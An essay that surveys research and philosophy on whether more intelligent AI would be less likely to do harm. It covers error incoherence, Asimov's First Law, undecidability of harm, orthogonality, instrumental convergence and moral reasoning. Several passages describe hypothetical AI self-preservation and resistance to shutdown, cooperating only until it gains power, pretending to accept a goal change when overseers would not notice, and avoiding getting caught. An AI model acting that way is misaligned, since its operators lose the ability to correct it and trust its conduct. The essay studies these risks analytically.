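A student who has learned the wrong formula gets the same wrong answer every time, while a student who is careless with arithmetic gets a different one each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how far AI models' mistakes are of each kind. They usually gave a model the same task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

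error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the correct answer and the model's average answer, so it measures consistent mistakes. Variance measures how much the individual answers scatter around that average. The model's error-incoherence is the fraction of its total error that comes from variance. It is 0 if all the mistakes are consistent and 1 if they are all erratic.

Two models that each get 20% of three-option questions wrong can differ greatly in error-incoherence. Suppose the first always misses the same questions and gives the same wrong answer to each one every time. Its error-incoherence is 0. The second has an 80% chance of getting any question right and is equally likely to pick either wrong option. Measured by squared error, one of the three methods that Hägele and colleagues tried, its total error is 0.40, with 0.06 from bias and 0.34 from variance, so its error-incoherence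 is 0.85.

Testers who find a consistent mistake can predict when it will happen again, and every copy of the model will probably make it. An erratic mistake may not appear in testing. Asking the model again often avoids the mistake, but that doesn't help if the model has already deleted a file or given an injection.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more erratic their mistakes became. This is partly because harder tasks take longer. But when the researchers compared attempts at the same task, the longer attempts had similar scores and much more erratic mistakes than the shorter ones. Sonnet 4 answered one question about being disconnected differently almost every time.

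The effect of model size was less clear. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer mistakes overall. Their remaining mistakes were more consistent on easy questions but tended to be more erratic on the hardest ones, though this last trend was noisy. The researchers also trained models of different sizes to find the lowest point of a mathematical function step by step. As these models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, so they seemed to learn the goal faster than they learned to reach it reliably.

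A model can have higher error-incoherence and still make fewer errors. If a small model makes 100 mistakes, half of them erratic, and a large one makes 20, three-quarters of them erratic, the large one makes 15 erratic mistakes and the small one makes 50. So these results are compatible with the tendency claim, but they count against the idea that capable models will fail only when they lack some piece of knowledge.

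In one test, combining several answers to the same question reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers but left bias unchanged. Hägele and colleagues point out that this method is impractical for actions in the world, because an agent usually can't go back to the starting point and try again.

The researchers conclude that future AIs may sometimes cause something like industrial accidents but are less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. Their evidence supports the warning about accidents better than the reassurance about goals. The models date from 2025, and the comparison of model sizes on real questions relied mainly on one family of models with at most 32 billion parameters. More importantly, the tasks had known correct answers, and the researchers did not think the models' training had rewarded the wrong thing. They accept that if it had, consistent errors could come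 to outweigh inconsistent ones as models became more capable.

### Forbidding all harm

A seemingly simpler approach is to forbid the machine to do any harm. The best-known rule of this kind is Asimov's First Law, which prohibits a robot from injuring a human being or letting one come to harm through inaction. Without the part about inaction, a robot could let a child drown without breaking the law.

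A robot surgeon bound by both parts of the First Law may have no permitted option. Operating might kill the patient, and so might leaving the patient alone. If the law forbids any chance of harm, it forbids both. The designers could tell the robot to choose whichever option is less likely to do harm, but then it would be accepting some risk, as a sensible surgeon does. The part about inaction also has no natural limit, because somebody is always in danger. A robot that took the law literally might abandon any job to go and rescue people, and its owner couldn't order it back, because in Asimov's scheme the duty to obey orders ranks below the First Law.

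In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) note that Asimov explored many situations in which his laws of robotics go wrong. They add that the laws work only if programmers are willing and able to build them in and the machine can't get around them.

In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) tried to make the idea of avoiding harm precise enough for a program to follow. Their software agent obeyed two kinds of constraint. One prohibited it from disturbing certain conditions, for example by deleting a file that had no backup. The other required it to undo certain changes before it finished. The agent searched for a plan that achieved its goal within these constraints, and did nothing if it couldn't find one. To guarantee success, they assumed that the agent knew the relevant facts, that nothing else was changing the world, and that its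 actions had predictable effects. Those assumptions are reasonable for some jobs on a computer, but not in a hospital or on a busy street.

A machine could instead refuse every act that carries any risk. Refusing also harms people, though they are harder to identify. Suppose that a treatment saves 1 patient in 100 and kills 1 in 100,000. If a machine refuses to give it to a million patients, it prevents 10 deaths and lets 10,000 people die. If Waymo's comparison is right, keeping its cars off the road until they could never crash would have led to about 841 more injury crashes, assuming people had driven those 271.3 million miles instead. The Habib family's complaint is also partly about inaction. They say that the chatbot should have warned someone, which a chatbot that simply refused to discuss suicide would not have done.

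It is more sensible for an AI to refuse a task only when the risk of harm is too high than to refuse whenever there is any risk, and to be much stricter about harms that are grave or irreversible. Developers have to set these limits in harmlessness training, which teaches a model to refuse or avoid acts that they class as harmful. But any limits that allow useful work in medicine or transport will also allow some accidents. A developer could prevent these accidents by sealing the machine off completely, but would then lose most of the benefit of building it.

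### No general test for harm

A machine that obeys a rule against harm also needs a way to tell which acts are harmful. When the act is running a computer program, there is a mathematical limit on how well anyone can do this. Alfonseca and colleagues (2021) prove that no program can correctly decide, for every program and every input, whether running it will harm people.

Their proof relies on the halting problem. Alan Turing showed that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop or run for ever. If there were such a test, someone could write a program that applied the test to itself and then did the opposite of the result, so the test would be wrong about that program. Alfonseca and colleagues then argue as follows:

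1. Suppose that a program called Harm always finishes, and correctly reports whether any given program will harm people when it runs on a given input.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that runs T on I without affecting the outside world. If T stops, HaltHarm then carries out an action that harms people.
3. HaltHarm harms people if and only if T stops.
4. So anyone could find out whether T stops by using Harm to check HaltHarm.
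5. T and I could be anything, so Harm would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Therefore Harm can't exist.

Making the checker more intelligent doesn't help, since the proof applies to every program that could do the checking. Even a superintelligence would have no test for harmlessness that worked on all of its own successors. The program being checked needn't be intelligent either. An ordinary programming language with one harmful command is enough for the proof, so despite the paper's title, the result applies equally to human-level AI and to much simpler software.

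But the proof rules out only a test that works for every program. It is easy to show that a program that prints the date and stops will not hurt anyone. Engineers use formal verification, which is mathematical proof that a program has certain properties, for safety-critical software such as train scheduling. The theorem also allows a checker that rejects every program it can't prove safe. Such a checker would reject some harmless programs, but it would never approve a harmful one if its proofs were sound.

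People can settle particular cases without a general test, as one of the paper's examples has since shown. A busy beaver is a program that writes the most symbols before stopping of any program its size on a very simple kind of computer. No general method can identify busy beavers. In 2016 the best five-state program found wrote 4,098 symbols in 47,176,870 steps, and about 40 others were still unresolved. In 2024 an online collaboration proved that the record could not be beaten.

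Alfonseca and colleagues reply that verification works only for very restricted programs, whereas a superintelligence would take the state of the world as its input. This is a good reason to expect verification to be very difficult, but it doesn't prove that verifying a particular machine is impossible, since developers can choose to build one that is easier to verify. Alfonseca and colleagues also cite Rice's theorem, which they take to show that no general test can detect any property that some programs have and others lack. Matthew Fox disagrees that the theorem always settles such questions about intelligent machines. He also thinks proofs may well be possible for particular systems, such as a proof that people can turn a certain kind of machine off.

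Any such proof depends on a description of the world as well as of the program. Engineers might prove that a car always brakes when its sensors detect a child within a certain distance, but they would still have to find out how often the sensors miss a child. Even if the sensors work, a child can run out from behind a parked van too late for any car to stop.

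## Whether intelligence settles what an agent wants

Skill prevents accidents because the agent doesn't want them to happen. It doesn't prevent deliberate harm in the same way, since a skilled poisoner kills more reliably than a clumsy one. Intelligence would stop a machine from choosing to hurt people only if it changed what the machine wants.

### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued that intelligence puts almost no limit on an agent's final goals. He used "intelligence" to mean skill at finding means to ends, which can serve any goal. He therefore pictured intelligence and final goals as two perpendicular axes, with a possible agent at more or less every point. For example, a highly intelligent AI could care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

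Such a goal sounds absurd partly because every highly intelligent agent we know is human. Bostrom compares the philosopher Hannah Arendt with the comedian Benny Hill. They seem vastly different to us, but their brains were nearly identical, and their minds were very similar compared with the full range of minds that could exist. Even an alien would probably care about food, injury and its offspring if it had evolved, but a machine needn't care about any of these.

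Bostrom's words "more or less" allow for some exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal. A mind that urgently wanted to be stupid, and could alter itself, would not stay intelligent for long. But none of his exceptions rules out a goal because it is harmful.

The thesis resembles David Hume's view that beliefs alone can't move anyone to act, because action also needs a desire. If Hume was right, an AI could learn that murder is wrong and still have no motive to avoid it. Bostrom welcomes this support but gives three reasons why the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong:

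- Beliefs might motivate an agent, but a strong enough desire could override them.
- An agent might become extremely intelligent without ever forming the beliefs that motivate.
- Someone might build a system so unlike a person that it has nothing we would call beliefs or desires, but which still searches effectively for ways to reach a goal.

People often do what they sincerely believe they shouldn't, so the point about overriding desires is the easiest to accept. The point about alien systems is more speculative because it depends on whether anyone can build such a system.

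Bostrom also avoids the word "rational", which many philosophers use in a more demanding sense. Derek Parfit imagined a man who plans for his own comfort in the usual way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom can agree, because the man might still be excellent at planning.

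### Whether such agents could exist

An agent may be impossible to build even if it is easy to imagine. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013) defends the narrower thesis that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complicated to use, such as one that takes twenty years to check.

His first example is AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that receives observations and a reward signal. AIXI considers every computer program that could have produced its observations and weights each ℓ-bit program by 2^−ℓ, so simpler explanations count for more. It then chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. This method doesn't depend on what the reward is for, so a designer could connect the signal to the number of lives saved or the number of lives lost, and AIXI would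 pursue either equally well.

No real computer could run AIXI, so Armstrong asks us to imagine an agent with AIXI's unlimited resources whose task is to design a workable machine with the same goal. If such a machine is possible, this agent would find it. The thought experiment doesn't prove that the machine is possible, but a critic must claim that, for at least one goal, no designer could ever succeed and even a rich and determined human society could not pursue the goal effectively. Armstrong thinks the claim about societies contradicts everything we know about human nature.

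His argument about human-level AI is simpler. People have been saints, serial killers, conceptual artists and enthusiastic spectators at public executions. If programmers can build a human-level AI at all, they can probably build one with any goal a person has had, if necessary by copying that person's brain.

An AI could also have final goals that no human has. People threatened with a gun will work hard at tasks they don't care about, and the threat doesn't make them less intelligent. Armstrong suggests building a similar arrangement into a single program. A simple part measures progress towards some goal and punishes a cleverer part for lack of progress. The cleverer part, whose only goal is to avoid punishment, then works towards whatever the simple part measures, and so does the program as a whole.

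Some people accept that intelligence doesn't settle what a human-level AI wants, but expect more intelligent machines to converge on a single morality. Armstrong quotes a commentator who asked how good at chess a computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry. He also describes an "oracle", a superintelligent AI that only answers questions about what would happen if someone took a given action. A less intelligent AI with a terrible goal could ask the oracle about each of its options and choose the most effective. Together, the two would be a superintelligent agent with a terrible goal. The oracle would refuse to answer only if it cared about something besides answering accurately.

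Armstrong accepts that his arguments don't prove the thesis for machines that people could build. He sees it mainly as a warning to AI designers that they can't rely on intelligence to produce good goals.

### Harm without malice

Since deliberate harm can be a means to something else, it doesn't require a cruel final goal. A burglar who ties up a homeowner may only want her silver. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, make the same point about machines. An agent that follows some criterion prefers action a to action b when

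V(a) > V(b)

where V is the expected value of the results according to that criterion. Hatred doesn't appear in the formula. If the criterion gives no value to people's welfare, people's welfare doesn't appear in it either.

Some instrumental goals are useful for a very wide range of final goals. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence. The idea goes back to the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) summarises his 2008 paper as arguing that an efficient agent will try to improve itself, keep its goal unchanged, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Nobody has to program these aims in, because they help with almost any goal. Staying on, for example, helps a coffee robot finish making coffee. Bostrom compares such aims to filling in a tax return. People don't have a drive to do it, but it keeps them out of trouble that would interfere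 with most other things they want.

These aims can bring an agent into conflict with people, who use resources it could use and may want to switch it off. Even a modest goal can have this effect. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could keep recounting them, because each count makes it slightly more certain that it succeeded. If it can acquire resources without any loss and has no better use for them, it will keep acquiring them so that it can keep checking.

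A calculation shows why staying switched on would suit so many goals. Suppose an agent can either accept being switched off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among nine others. If each of the ten outcomes is equally likely to be the one it values most, staying on is the better choice for nine goals out of ten. Sienicki and Sienicki describe theorems by Turner and colleagues (2021) that develop this idea for perfectly optimal agents in environments with certain symmetries. They point out that these theorems don't show trained systems will seek power. A trained system may not act optimally, and its goal is not drawn at random.

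An agent's reasons for seeking power also depend on its situation. It has no need to keep running if its task is finished or another system can take over. Bostrom adds that acquiring more resources may not be worthwhile for agents that compete with others of similar power. A human-level AI might be in that position, at least at first, but some people steal even though they are in the same position.

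*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) treats the claim that artificial agents will pursue power as a claim about a default tendency among instrumentally rational agents with most possible final goals. According to the paper, the philosophers Gallow and Thorstad mainly criticise the arguments for this tendency and don't claim to make a comprehensive case that it is absent. So the tendency is neither well established nor refuted.

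An agent can also behave well for a while for instrumental reasons. An AI that only wants to calculate digits of pi might cooperate with people for as long as cooperation produces more digits. Bostrom warns that it would stop cooperating as soon as it expected to get more digits by destroying people. Years of good conduct would then be poor evidence of what it would do with more power.

### A planner that weighs harm

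A small example separates skill at planning from concern about harm. Suppose that a planner scores each plan as

score = reward − w × harm

where w is the weight it gives to avoiding harm, like the λ that Richens and colleagues use. Plan A earns 6 and harms nobody. Plan B earns 10 and does 5 units of harm, so it scores 10 − 5w. The planner picks B if 10 − 5w is more than 6, which means if w is below 0.8.

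Now suppose the planner gets better at finding plans while w stays the same. It might find plan C, which earns 11 and harms nobody. C beats A and B unless w is negative, so a planner that would have chosen B now chooses C and does no harm. Something similar happens when a factory's engineers discover a process that is cheaper and cleaner.

But the planner might also find plan D, which earns 14 and does 5 units of harm. D scores 14 − 5w, so it beats C if w is below 0.6. If the planner has found D but not C, D only has to beat A, which it does if w is below 1.6.

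| Plans found | w = 0.5 | w = 0.7 | w = 1 | w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | B, harm 5 | B, harm 5 | A, no harm | A, no harm |
| A, B and C | C, no harm | C, no harm | C, no harm | C, no harm |
| A, B and D | D, harm 5 | D, harm 5 | D, harm 5 | A, no harm |
| All four | D, harm 5 | C, no harm | C, no harm | C, no harm |

When w is 1, a planner that knows only plans A and B is harmless. It becomes harmful when it discovers D, although it gives harm the same weight as before. Finding more plans can never lower the best available score if the search itself takes nothing away from the score, as Sienicki and Sienicki note in more general terms. But harm is only one part of the score, so it can increase while the score improves.

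For planners like this, the tendency claim depends on which plans a better search finds. More intelligent planners will do less harm if those plans are mostly like C, but more if the plans are mostly like D and the planners give harm too little weight. With w at 2, a plan that does 5 units of harm must earn more than 21 to beat C. A still better planner might find such a plan, so if there is no limit to what a plan can earn, no finite weight will always prevent harm.

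Suppose a planner predicts how much harm each plan will do and gives avoiding that harm a weight, w, when it chooses between plans. If w is positive, better predictions help it avoid accidents. If w is zero, it ignores those predictions, however accurate they are. If w is negative, as it would be for a sadist, better predictions help it hurt people. Few real agents contain a single number like w, but people differ in how much they will give up to avoid hurting someone, and equally skilled planners can differ in the same way.

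### Why an agent would keep its goals

Even a very intelligent planner that cares too little about harming people might not choose to care more, as suggested by a thought experiment about Mahatma Gandhi that erratio discusses on LessWrong. Someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make murder seem acceptable to him without changing any of his other values. He refuses it because he doesn't want his future self to kill people. He judges the pill by his current values, not by the ones it would give him.

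The planner would reason in the same way. With all four plans available and w at 0.5, it picks D, which scores 11.5. Suppose someone offers to raise w to 2. The planner can predict that it would then pick C, which scores only 11 by its present weight, so it refuses. A planner whose w is already 2 would refuse to lower it to 0.5, because it would then pick D, which scores 4 by its present weight, instead of C, which scores 11. Intelligence helps both planners predict what the change would do, but it gives neither a reason to accept it.

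Bostrom lists some exceptions. An agent might change its goals so that others will trust it, or because others care what its goals are. It might have a goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate. It might drop part of a goal that takes more resources to store than it is worth. If the planner's operators threatened to switch it off unless it accepted a w of 2, it would accept, because accepting would score 11 and being switched off would score 0. It would do better still by pretending to accept, if the operators wouldn't find out.

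In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) imagines a powerful AI that kidnaps an AI that only wants paperclips and orders it to care about preserving ecosystems instead. If the captive refuses, the kidnapper will destroy it and every paperclip the kidnapper finds. If the captive obeys, the kidnapper will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The captive changes its goal because doing so will lead to more paperclips. Such a change could make an AI safer, but it would depend on someone having the power to threaten or reward the AI.

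People change their goals more readily. Someone who doesn't much like children may decide to have one, expecting to love it for its own sake. Bostrom suggests that they may already want to become someone who loves their child, and that we often don't know exactly what our final goals are. A human-level AI might be just as unsure. It would then have less reason to protect its goals, which could drift towards cruelty as easily as towards kindness.

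### Two senses of "intelligence"

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon (2021) object that people who warn about AI use "intelligence" in two senses. The orthogonality thesis is plausible for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways of reaching a given goal. But the claim that a superintelligent AI would escape human control seems to require general intelligence, which includes the ability to question one's goals. For example, an adult playing chess with a small child can realise that the point is for both to enjoy the game, and let the child win.

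Müller and Cannon illustrate the objection with a vastly improved program for the board game Go. People who give the usual warnings assume the program could work out that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why a program that can reason so far beyond the game could never think that some things matter more than winning it. It seems arbitrary to them to assume that the program could have the dangerous thoughts but not the ethical ones.

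Häggström replies that the program could have the ethical thoughts but might not accept them. If "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go, then killing everyone has no negative utility as long as the number of wins stays the same, and intelligence would help the program reject the false claim that it does. If "negative utility" instead means less happiness or more suffering, the program could agree that killing everyone has negative utility and still not care. To judge whether its goal is good, the program needs a standard for comparing goals, and its present goal is the only standard it has.

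He admits this is partly circular, because it assumes an intelligent agent can have a stable final goal of this kind. The reply would also fail if an objective morality existed that every sufficiently intelligent agent could discover and would feel compelled to follow. That would require several disputed claims about moral knowledge and motivation to all be true.

Müller and Cannon are right that an AI able to plan across the whole world could probably also question its goals, but it could question a goal carefully and still keep it. They also say that the orthogonality thesis denies any relation between intelligence and the ability to reflect on goals, which is more than Bostrom claims.

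People can also question a harmful goal and keep it. A poisoner may spend months asking himself whether he really wants his uncle's money that badly, and decide that he does. He has general intelligence in Müller and Cannon's sense, including the ability to revise his goals. So their objection may weaken one argument that AI could wipe out humanity, but it doesn't weaken the compatibility claim. They also accept that a highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people design or use it badly.

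A related complaint is that a machine would be stupid to cover the world in paperclips, however good it was at making them. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) uses "wisdom" for the ability to ask whether a goal is worth pursuing, and rejects the view that wisdom is just intelligence with more computing power and better data. The paper adds that wisdom is currently harder to measure than intelligence because it has no benchmarks. A company could therefore know that it had built a very intelligent machine without knowing whether the machine was wise.

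### Goals that depend on intelligence

In *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024), Jessica Taylor thinks that intelligence and goals are partly linked. She rejects the idea that all agents converge on the same goals as they become more intelligent, partly because something like a paperclip maximiser seems possible. But she doubts that anyone can neatly separate an agent into a part that thinks and a part that wants. She calls the relationship "oblique" because it would be a slanting line on Bostrom's graph.

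Some of her examples are about animals. An animal whose brain is too simple for social life is unlikely to have the values of a social animal, and one that can't do mathematics won't appreciate an elegant proof. These examples show that some goals require a certain amount of intelligence, which Bostrom had already granted, but not that more intelligence removes harmful goals. Revenge also seems to require a fairly capable mind, since the avenger has to remember who did what.

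Taylor also considers how long a program would have to be to combine a given goal with a given level of intelligence. In her reading, a strong version of the orthogonality thesis implies roughly that

length(agent) = length(intelligence) + length(goal) + a constant

If some goals share code with intelligence, a program for an agent with one of those goals could be shorter than the code for intelligence and the code for the goal added together. Curiosity might be one such goal, because an agent that likes finding things out will also learn. Shorter programs are generally easier to find by chance, so some combinations of goals and intelligence could be much more common than others, even if all of them were possible.

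Another difficulty is that an agent describes its goals in terms of its picture of the world, which learning can change. Taylor compares this to discovering that a house has more rooms than you thought, connected in different ways. The old map no longer fits, and instructions based on it need reinterpreting. She doubts there is a satisfactory general method for translating goals from the old picture to the new one. One commenter replied that any coherent goal should still be reachable for an arbitrarily intelligent agent, provided it uses concepts that closely match reality.

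If Taylor is right, an AI's goals may shift as it learns, even if it tries to preserve them as Gandhi does by refusing the pill. This complicates the orthogonality thesis, but it doesn't make intelligent machines safer. Taylor suspects that goals and intelligence are quite closely linked, but she also thinks it is impossible to align a superintelligence with people's current values.

### What is possible and what is likely

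The orthogonality thesis shows at most that an intelligent agent with harmful goals is possible, which doesn't make one likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people defend the claim about possibility and then reason as if they had shown that hostile AI is likely. It adds that this may have led people to give AI work too high a priority.

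This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats the thesis as a forecast. Bostrom says it concerns what is logically possible and does not imply that giving an AI any particular goal would be easy. That applies to harmless goals as well as harmful ones. He also says it would probably be easier to build a superintelligence that only wants to calculate pi than one that values human welfare, but orthogonality alone does not support that prediction.

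The orthogonality thesis is less convincing now that companies train AI on vast amounts of human writing. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues that it doesn't apply to large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, because they pick up human values along with human knowledge. He thinks they need those values to tell what is relevant. Without them, he argues, a machine would face too many possibilities to consider (the frame problem) and could never calculate which action best served its goal. He concludes that the predictions of instrumental convergence fail too.

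Heylighen is probably right that training on human writing makes some goals much more likely than others. It is hard to imagine such a model caring only about sand. But human writing also contains a lot of greed and revenge, so it isn't obvious that a model would learn only the better values. Harmful plans also don't need the perfect calculation that the frame problem rules out. A burglar can't foresee every consequence of a burglary, but he can see that the homeowner might call the police. Similarly, a machine needn't calculate everything to notice that it can't finish a job if someone switches it off.

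Heylighen also argues that language models have no drives of their own and take their goals from the user's prompt. If so, there is less reason to fear that they will seize power for themselves. But such a model could apply the same intelligence to very different ends. It could help a nurse check a dose, and it could also help a poisoner choose one unless its learned values led it to refuse.

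## Whether understanding morality would stop an agent from doing harm

People sometimes stop doing something because they come to see that it is wrong. A man reads about factory farming and gives up meat, although he likes the taste as much as before. If a machine could change in the same way, its original goals would matter less, because it could reason its way to better ones. This idea gives the necessity claim its strongest support:

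1. There are moral truths, and they forbid harming people.
2. A sufficiently intelligent agent would discover them.
3. An agent that discovered them would be moved to obey them.

On this argument, a sufficiently intelligent agent would not harm people, whatever its makers wanted. This establishes the necessity claim only if the intelligence required is no greater than a capable person's.

### Whether moral truths would protect people

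Philosophers disagree about whether there are any moral truths. J. L. Mackie thought all moral claims are false because nothing in the world could make them true. If he was right, there are no moral truths for a machine to discover.

Even if an AI discovered moral truths and acted on them, those truths might not favour humans. *What might superintelligences value?* (Oxford University Press, 2015) raises the possibility that superintelligences would all discover the same cosmic purpose, or a God to whom humans are irrelevant. A machine designed to be friendly might then reluctantly disregard humans. Nobody has much evidence for or against this, but it is a mistake to assume that a true morality would put humans first.

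Some moral theories even call for harm. According to negative utilitarianism, what matters is reducing suffering. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, point out that a powerful machine with this aim would apparently look for a way to kill everyone painlessly, since nobody suffers if nobody exists. Few people accept that theory, but most think morality allows some harm, such as imprisoning a murderer, so a machine that followed ordinary morality perfectly would still harm some people. A defender of the necessity claim would probably settle for a machine that never harms anyone wrongly.

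### Whether intelligence is enough to find them

Moral reasoning needs a starting point, just as mathematics needs axioms. Intelligent beings anywhere in the galaxy would presumably discover that 7 is a prime number, and perhaps that torture is wrong, but both discoveries depend on where their reasoning starts. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, once thought that a mind with no idea of morality would at least see that it ought to think about morality. In *Could Anything Be Right?* he argues instead that thinking means carrying out a particular computation, and that such a mind would have no reason to trust any computation more than a Ouija board.

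People get the starting points for their moral reasoning from evolution and upbringing. A machine can get them from human writing, but then its moral conclusions will depend on which texts it learned from as well as on how well it reasons.

Philosophers have had good starting points and high intelligence, but after more than two thousand years they still don't agree on a moral theory, so many very intelligent people must be wrong. Muehlhauser and Helm describe a "merry-go-round" on which every moral theory meets a counterexample. For example, if only pleasure matters, people should plug themselves into a machine that stimulates it. If promises are absolute, someone on the way to a lunch appointment shouldn't stop to save the victim of a car crash.

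The necessity claim doesn't require a complete moral theory, though. Almost everyone knows it is wrong to poison your uncle for his money, and a human-level AI would at least know that people call it wrong. The claim about discovery is plausible for obvious cases like this.

*The Superwisdom Thesis*, a forum post, defines intelligence as including the ability to tell what is valuable from what is worthless. But a chess program can tell good moves from bad ones without being able to tell kindness from cruelty. An agent can be excellent at judging things by a terrible standard.

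### The amoralist

A con man who talks pensioners out of their savings over the phone might be able to explain why this is wrong better than most people can. He might also know how frightened his victims will be, and still not care. Philosophers call someone like this an amoralist, and they disagree about whether such a person could exist.

Moral internalism is the view that sincerely judging an act wrong motivates a person, at least somewhat, not to do it. An internalist has to deny that the con man is sincere. On this view, he uses "wrong" to mean what other people call wrong. He is like a blind woman who has never seen red but can label every tomato correctly using a device that reads out colours.

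Externalists believe the con man. They think a person can judge an act wrong without caring about it, and that most people do care because they have a standing desire to do what is right, which the con man lacks.

Internalists can point out that when people change their moral opinions, their motives usually change too, as with the man who gave up meat. Externalists can explain this equally well, since a man who already wants to do right will stop eating meat once he thinks it is wrong. Depression counts against the simplest form of internalism, because a depressed woman may judge that she ought to visit her mother and yet feel no motivation to go. Michael Smith and other philosophers therefore hold only that moral judgements motivate people who are rational in practical matters.

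A machine could know what people call wrong and still harm them, whether internalism or externalism is true. If externalism is true, the machine could know that killing is wrong and have no motivation to avoid it. If internalism is true, a machine without that motivation doesn't really judge killing wrong, but it could still predict exactly what people will call wrong and use those predictions to avoid getting caught.

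### Whether reason requires respect for others

Philosophers in the tradition of Immanuel Kant think the amoralist is making a mistake in his reasoning. Christine Korsgaard's *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) contains one of the best-known arguments for this. In outline:

1. An agent that can reflect is able to step back from any desire and ask whether it is a good reason to act.
2. It answers by appealing to some idea of who it is, such as a parent or a doctor.
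3. That role gives it reasons only because it endorses the role, so it must value its own capacity to choose.
4. Reasons are public, like the meanings of words, so what counts as a reason for one agent has to count for others too.
5. It must therefore value the same capacity in everyone else.

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, observes that if a view like this is right, and an agent must be coherent to be intelligent, then every superintelligence will be ethical. He also reports Allan Gibbard's reply that it seems possible for a Caligula to be thoroughly coherent and still want to cause as much suffering as he can.

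Caligula can object at step 4. He can agree that his victims have an excellent reason to escape but deny that this gives him any reason to stop. Similarly, a chess player sees that her opponent has a reason to protect his king without having any reason to protect it herself.

David Enoch makes a different objection. Even if being an agent commits someone to respecting others, we can imagine a "shmagent", which does nearly everything an agent does but lacks that commitment. Enoch asks why anybody should mind being one. Engineers could build something like this, since a planner can compare scores and pick the highest without evaluating whether its desires are good reasons. Muehlhauser and Helm likewise see no reason to think that a machine would be open to moral argument just because it is good at reaching its goals.

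A Kantian could answer that a human-level AI must be able to do moral philosophy, because capable people can. The AI could then follow Korsgaard's argument, but Gibbard followed it and was not persuaded. Kant himself thought that morality comes to human beings as a command because we don't reliably do what reason requires.

### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

Yudkowsky now warns that AI could wipe out humanity, but as a teenager he was sure that a superintelligence would be good. In *My Childhood Death Spiral* he remembers someone asking him how he knew. He thought it was obvious, since he had used his own intelligence to construct his code of ethics, and nobody could explain the prisoner's dilemma, a standard puzzle about cooperation, to a chimpanzee.

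By 1997 he had a more elaborate argument, which he reconstructs in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*. If life has no meaning, every outcome is worth zero, so that possibility can't affect any decision. People should therefore act as if life has a meaning and build a superintelligence to find out what it is. By this reasoning, anyone who objected that the superintelligence would kill everybody was claiming either that killing everybody was right or that nothing was right.

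He later found his mistake. He had thought of "should" as a force that would bind any mind that worked it out, and had unknowingly assumed that people mean this same force when they say "right".

In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, Yudkowsky writes that his doubts began in 2000, when it occurred to him that some people might prefer not to be killed even if life was meaningless, probably including Brian Atkins, who was paying for his research. Yudkowsky still expected the machine to find its own morality, but he started working out what to write into it as a fallback. Having to think about how to program a morality made the subject less mysterious to him.

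According to *My Naturalistic Awakening*, a science fiction story Yudkowsky was writing finally changed his mind. The story was about a physical effect that forced certain outcomes without any thought. Comparing this effect with natural selection and human intelligence, he saw that all three narrow the future to a small range of possibilities. A machine could narrow the future to any outcome, depending on how it scored outcomes. He realised that his own 1997 design would have killed everyone for nothing and turned whatever it could reach into general-purpose tools, including computers with no programs to run.

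A commenter called Roko objected that some minds, including his own, don't work by maximising a score. Yudkowsky agreed that human minds don't. His argument therefore doesn't describe every intelligent machine, but one possible machine that understands morality and ignores it is enough to refute the claim that understanding morality necessarily leads an agent to act on it. *No Universally Compelling Arguments* concludes that the validity of a moral claim can't depend on its power to persuade every possible mind. Moral truths could still exist, but some minds could know them without changing their behaviour.

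### Convergence with and without Kant

In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers took seriously the hopeful possibility that more intelligent machines would also be more moral. On Hume's view, a system could value anything, however intelligent and rational it is. But if Kant was right that a fully rational system will also be fully moral, rapid growth in machine intelligence might bring a "morality explosion" with it.

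Chalmers leaned towards Hume. He noted that Kant may have had in mind a special kind of rationality that already includes morality, and a machine could become more intelligent without gaining that kind of rationality. He added that if Kant was right, a machine that could reject bad values as irrational could also reject the values its makers gave it, which would make later machines harder to control. The hope that reason would make a machine moral depends on machines becoming far more rational than we are, and a human-level AI might be no more rational than a human.

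Petersen tries to reach a similar conclusion without assuming that Kant was right. He starts by pointing out that even "maximize paperclips" is too vague to program completely. Programmers would have to decide whether to count staples, clips 20 nanometres long, and clips that can never hold paper because all the paper and people have been turned into paperclips. They can't answer every such question in advance, so the machine has to learn what its goal is.

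Häggström argued that a machine can judge goals only by the goal it already has. If so, it sounds impossible for a machine to reason its way to a new goal. Petersen suggests that it could instead judge goals by coherence, which means fitting beliefs, plans and possible goals together with as little conflict as possible. Scrooge may have done something like this when he came to value good cheer above money.

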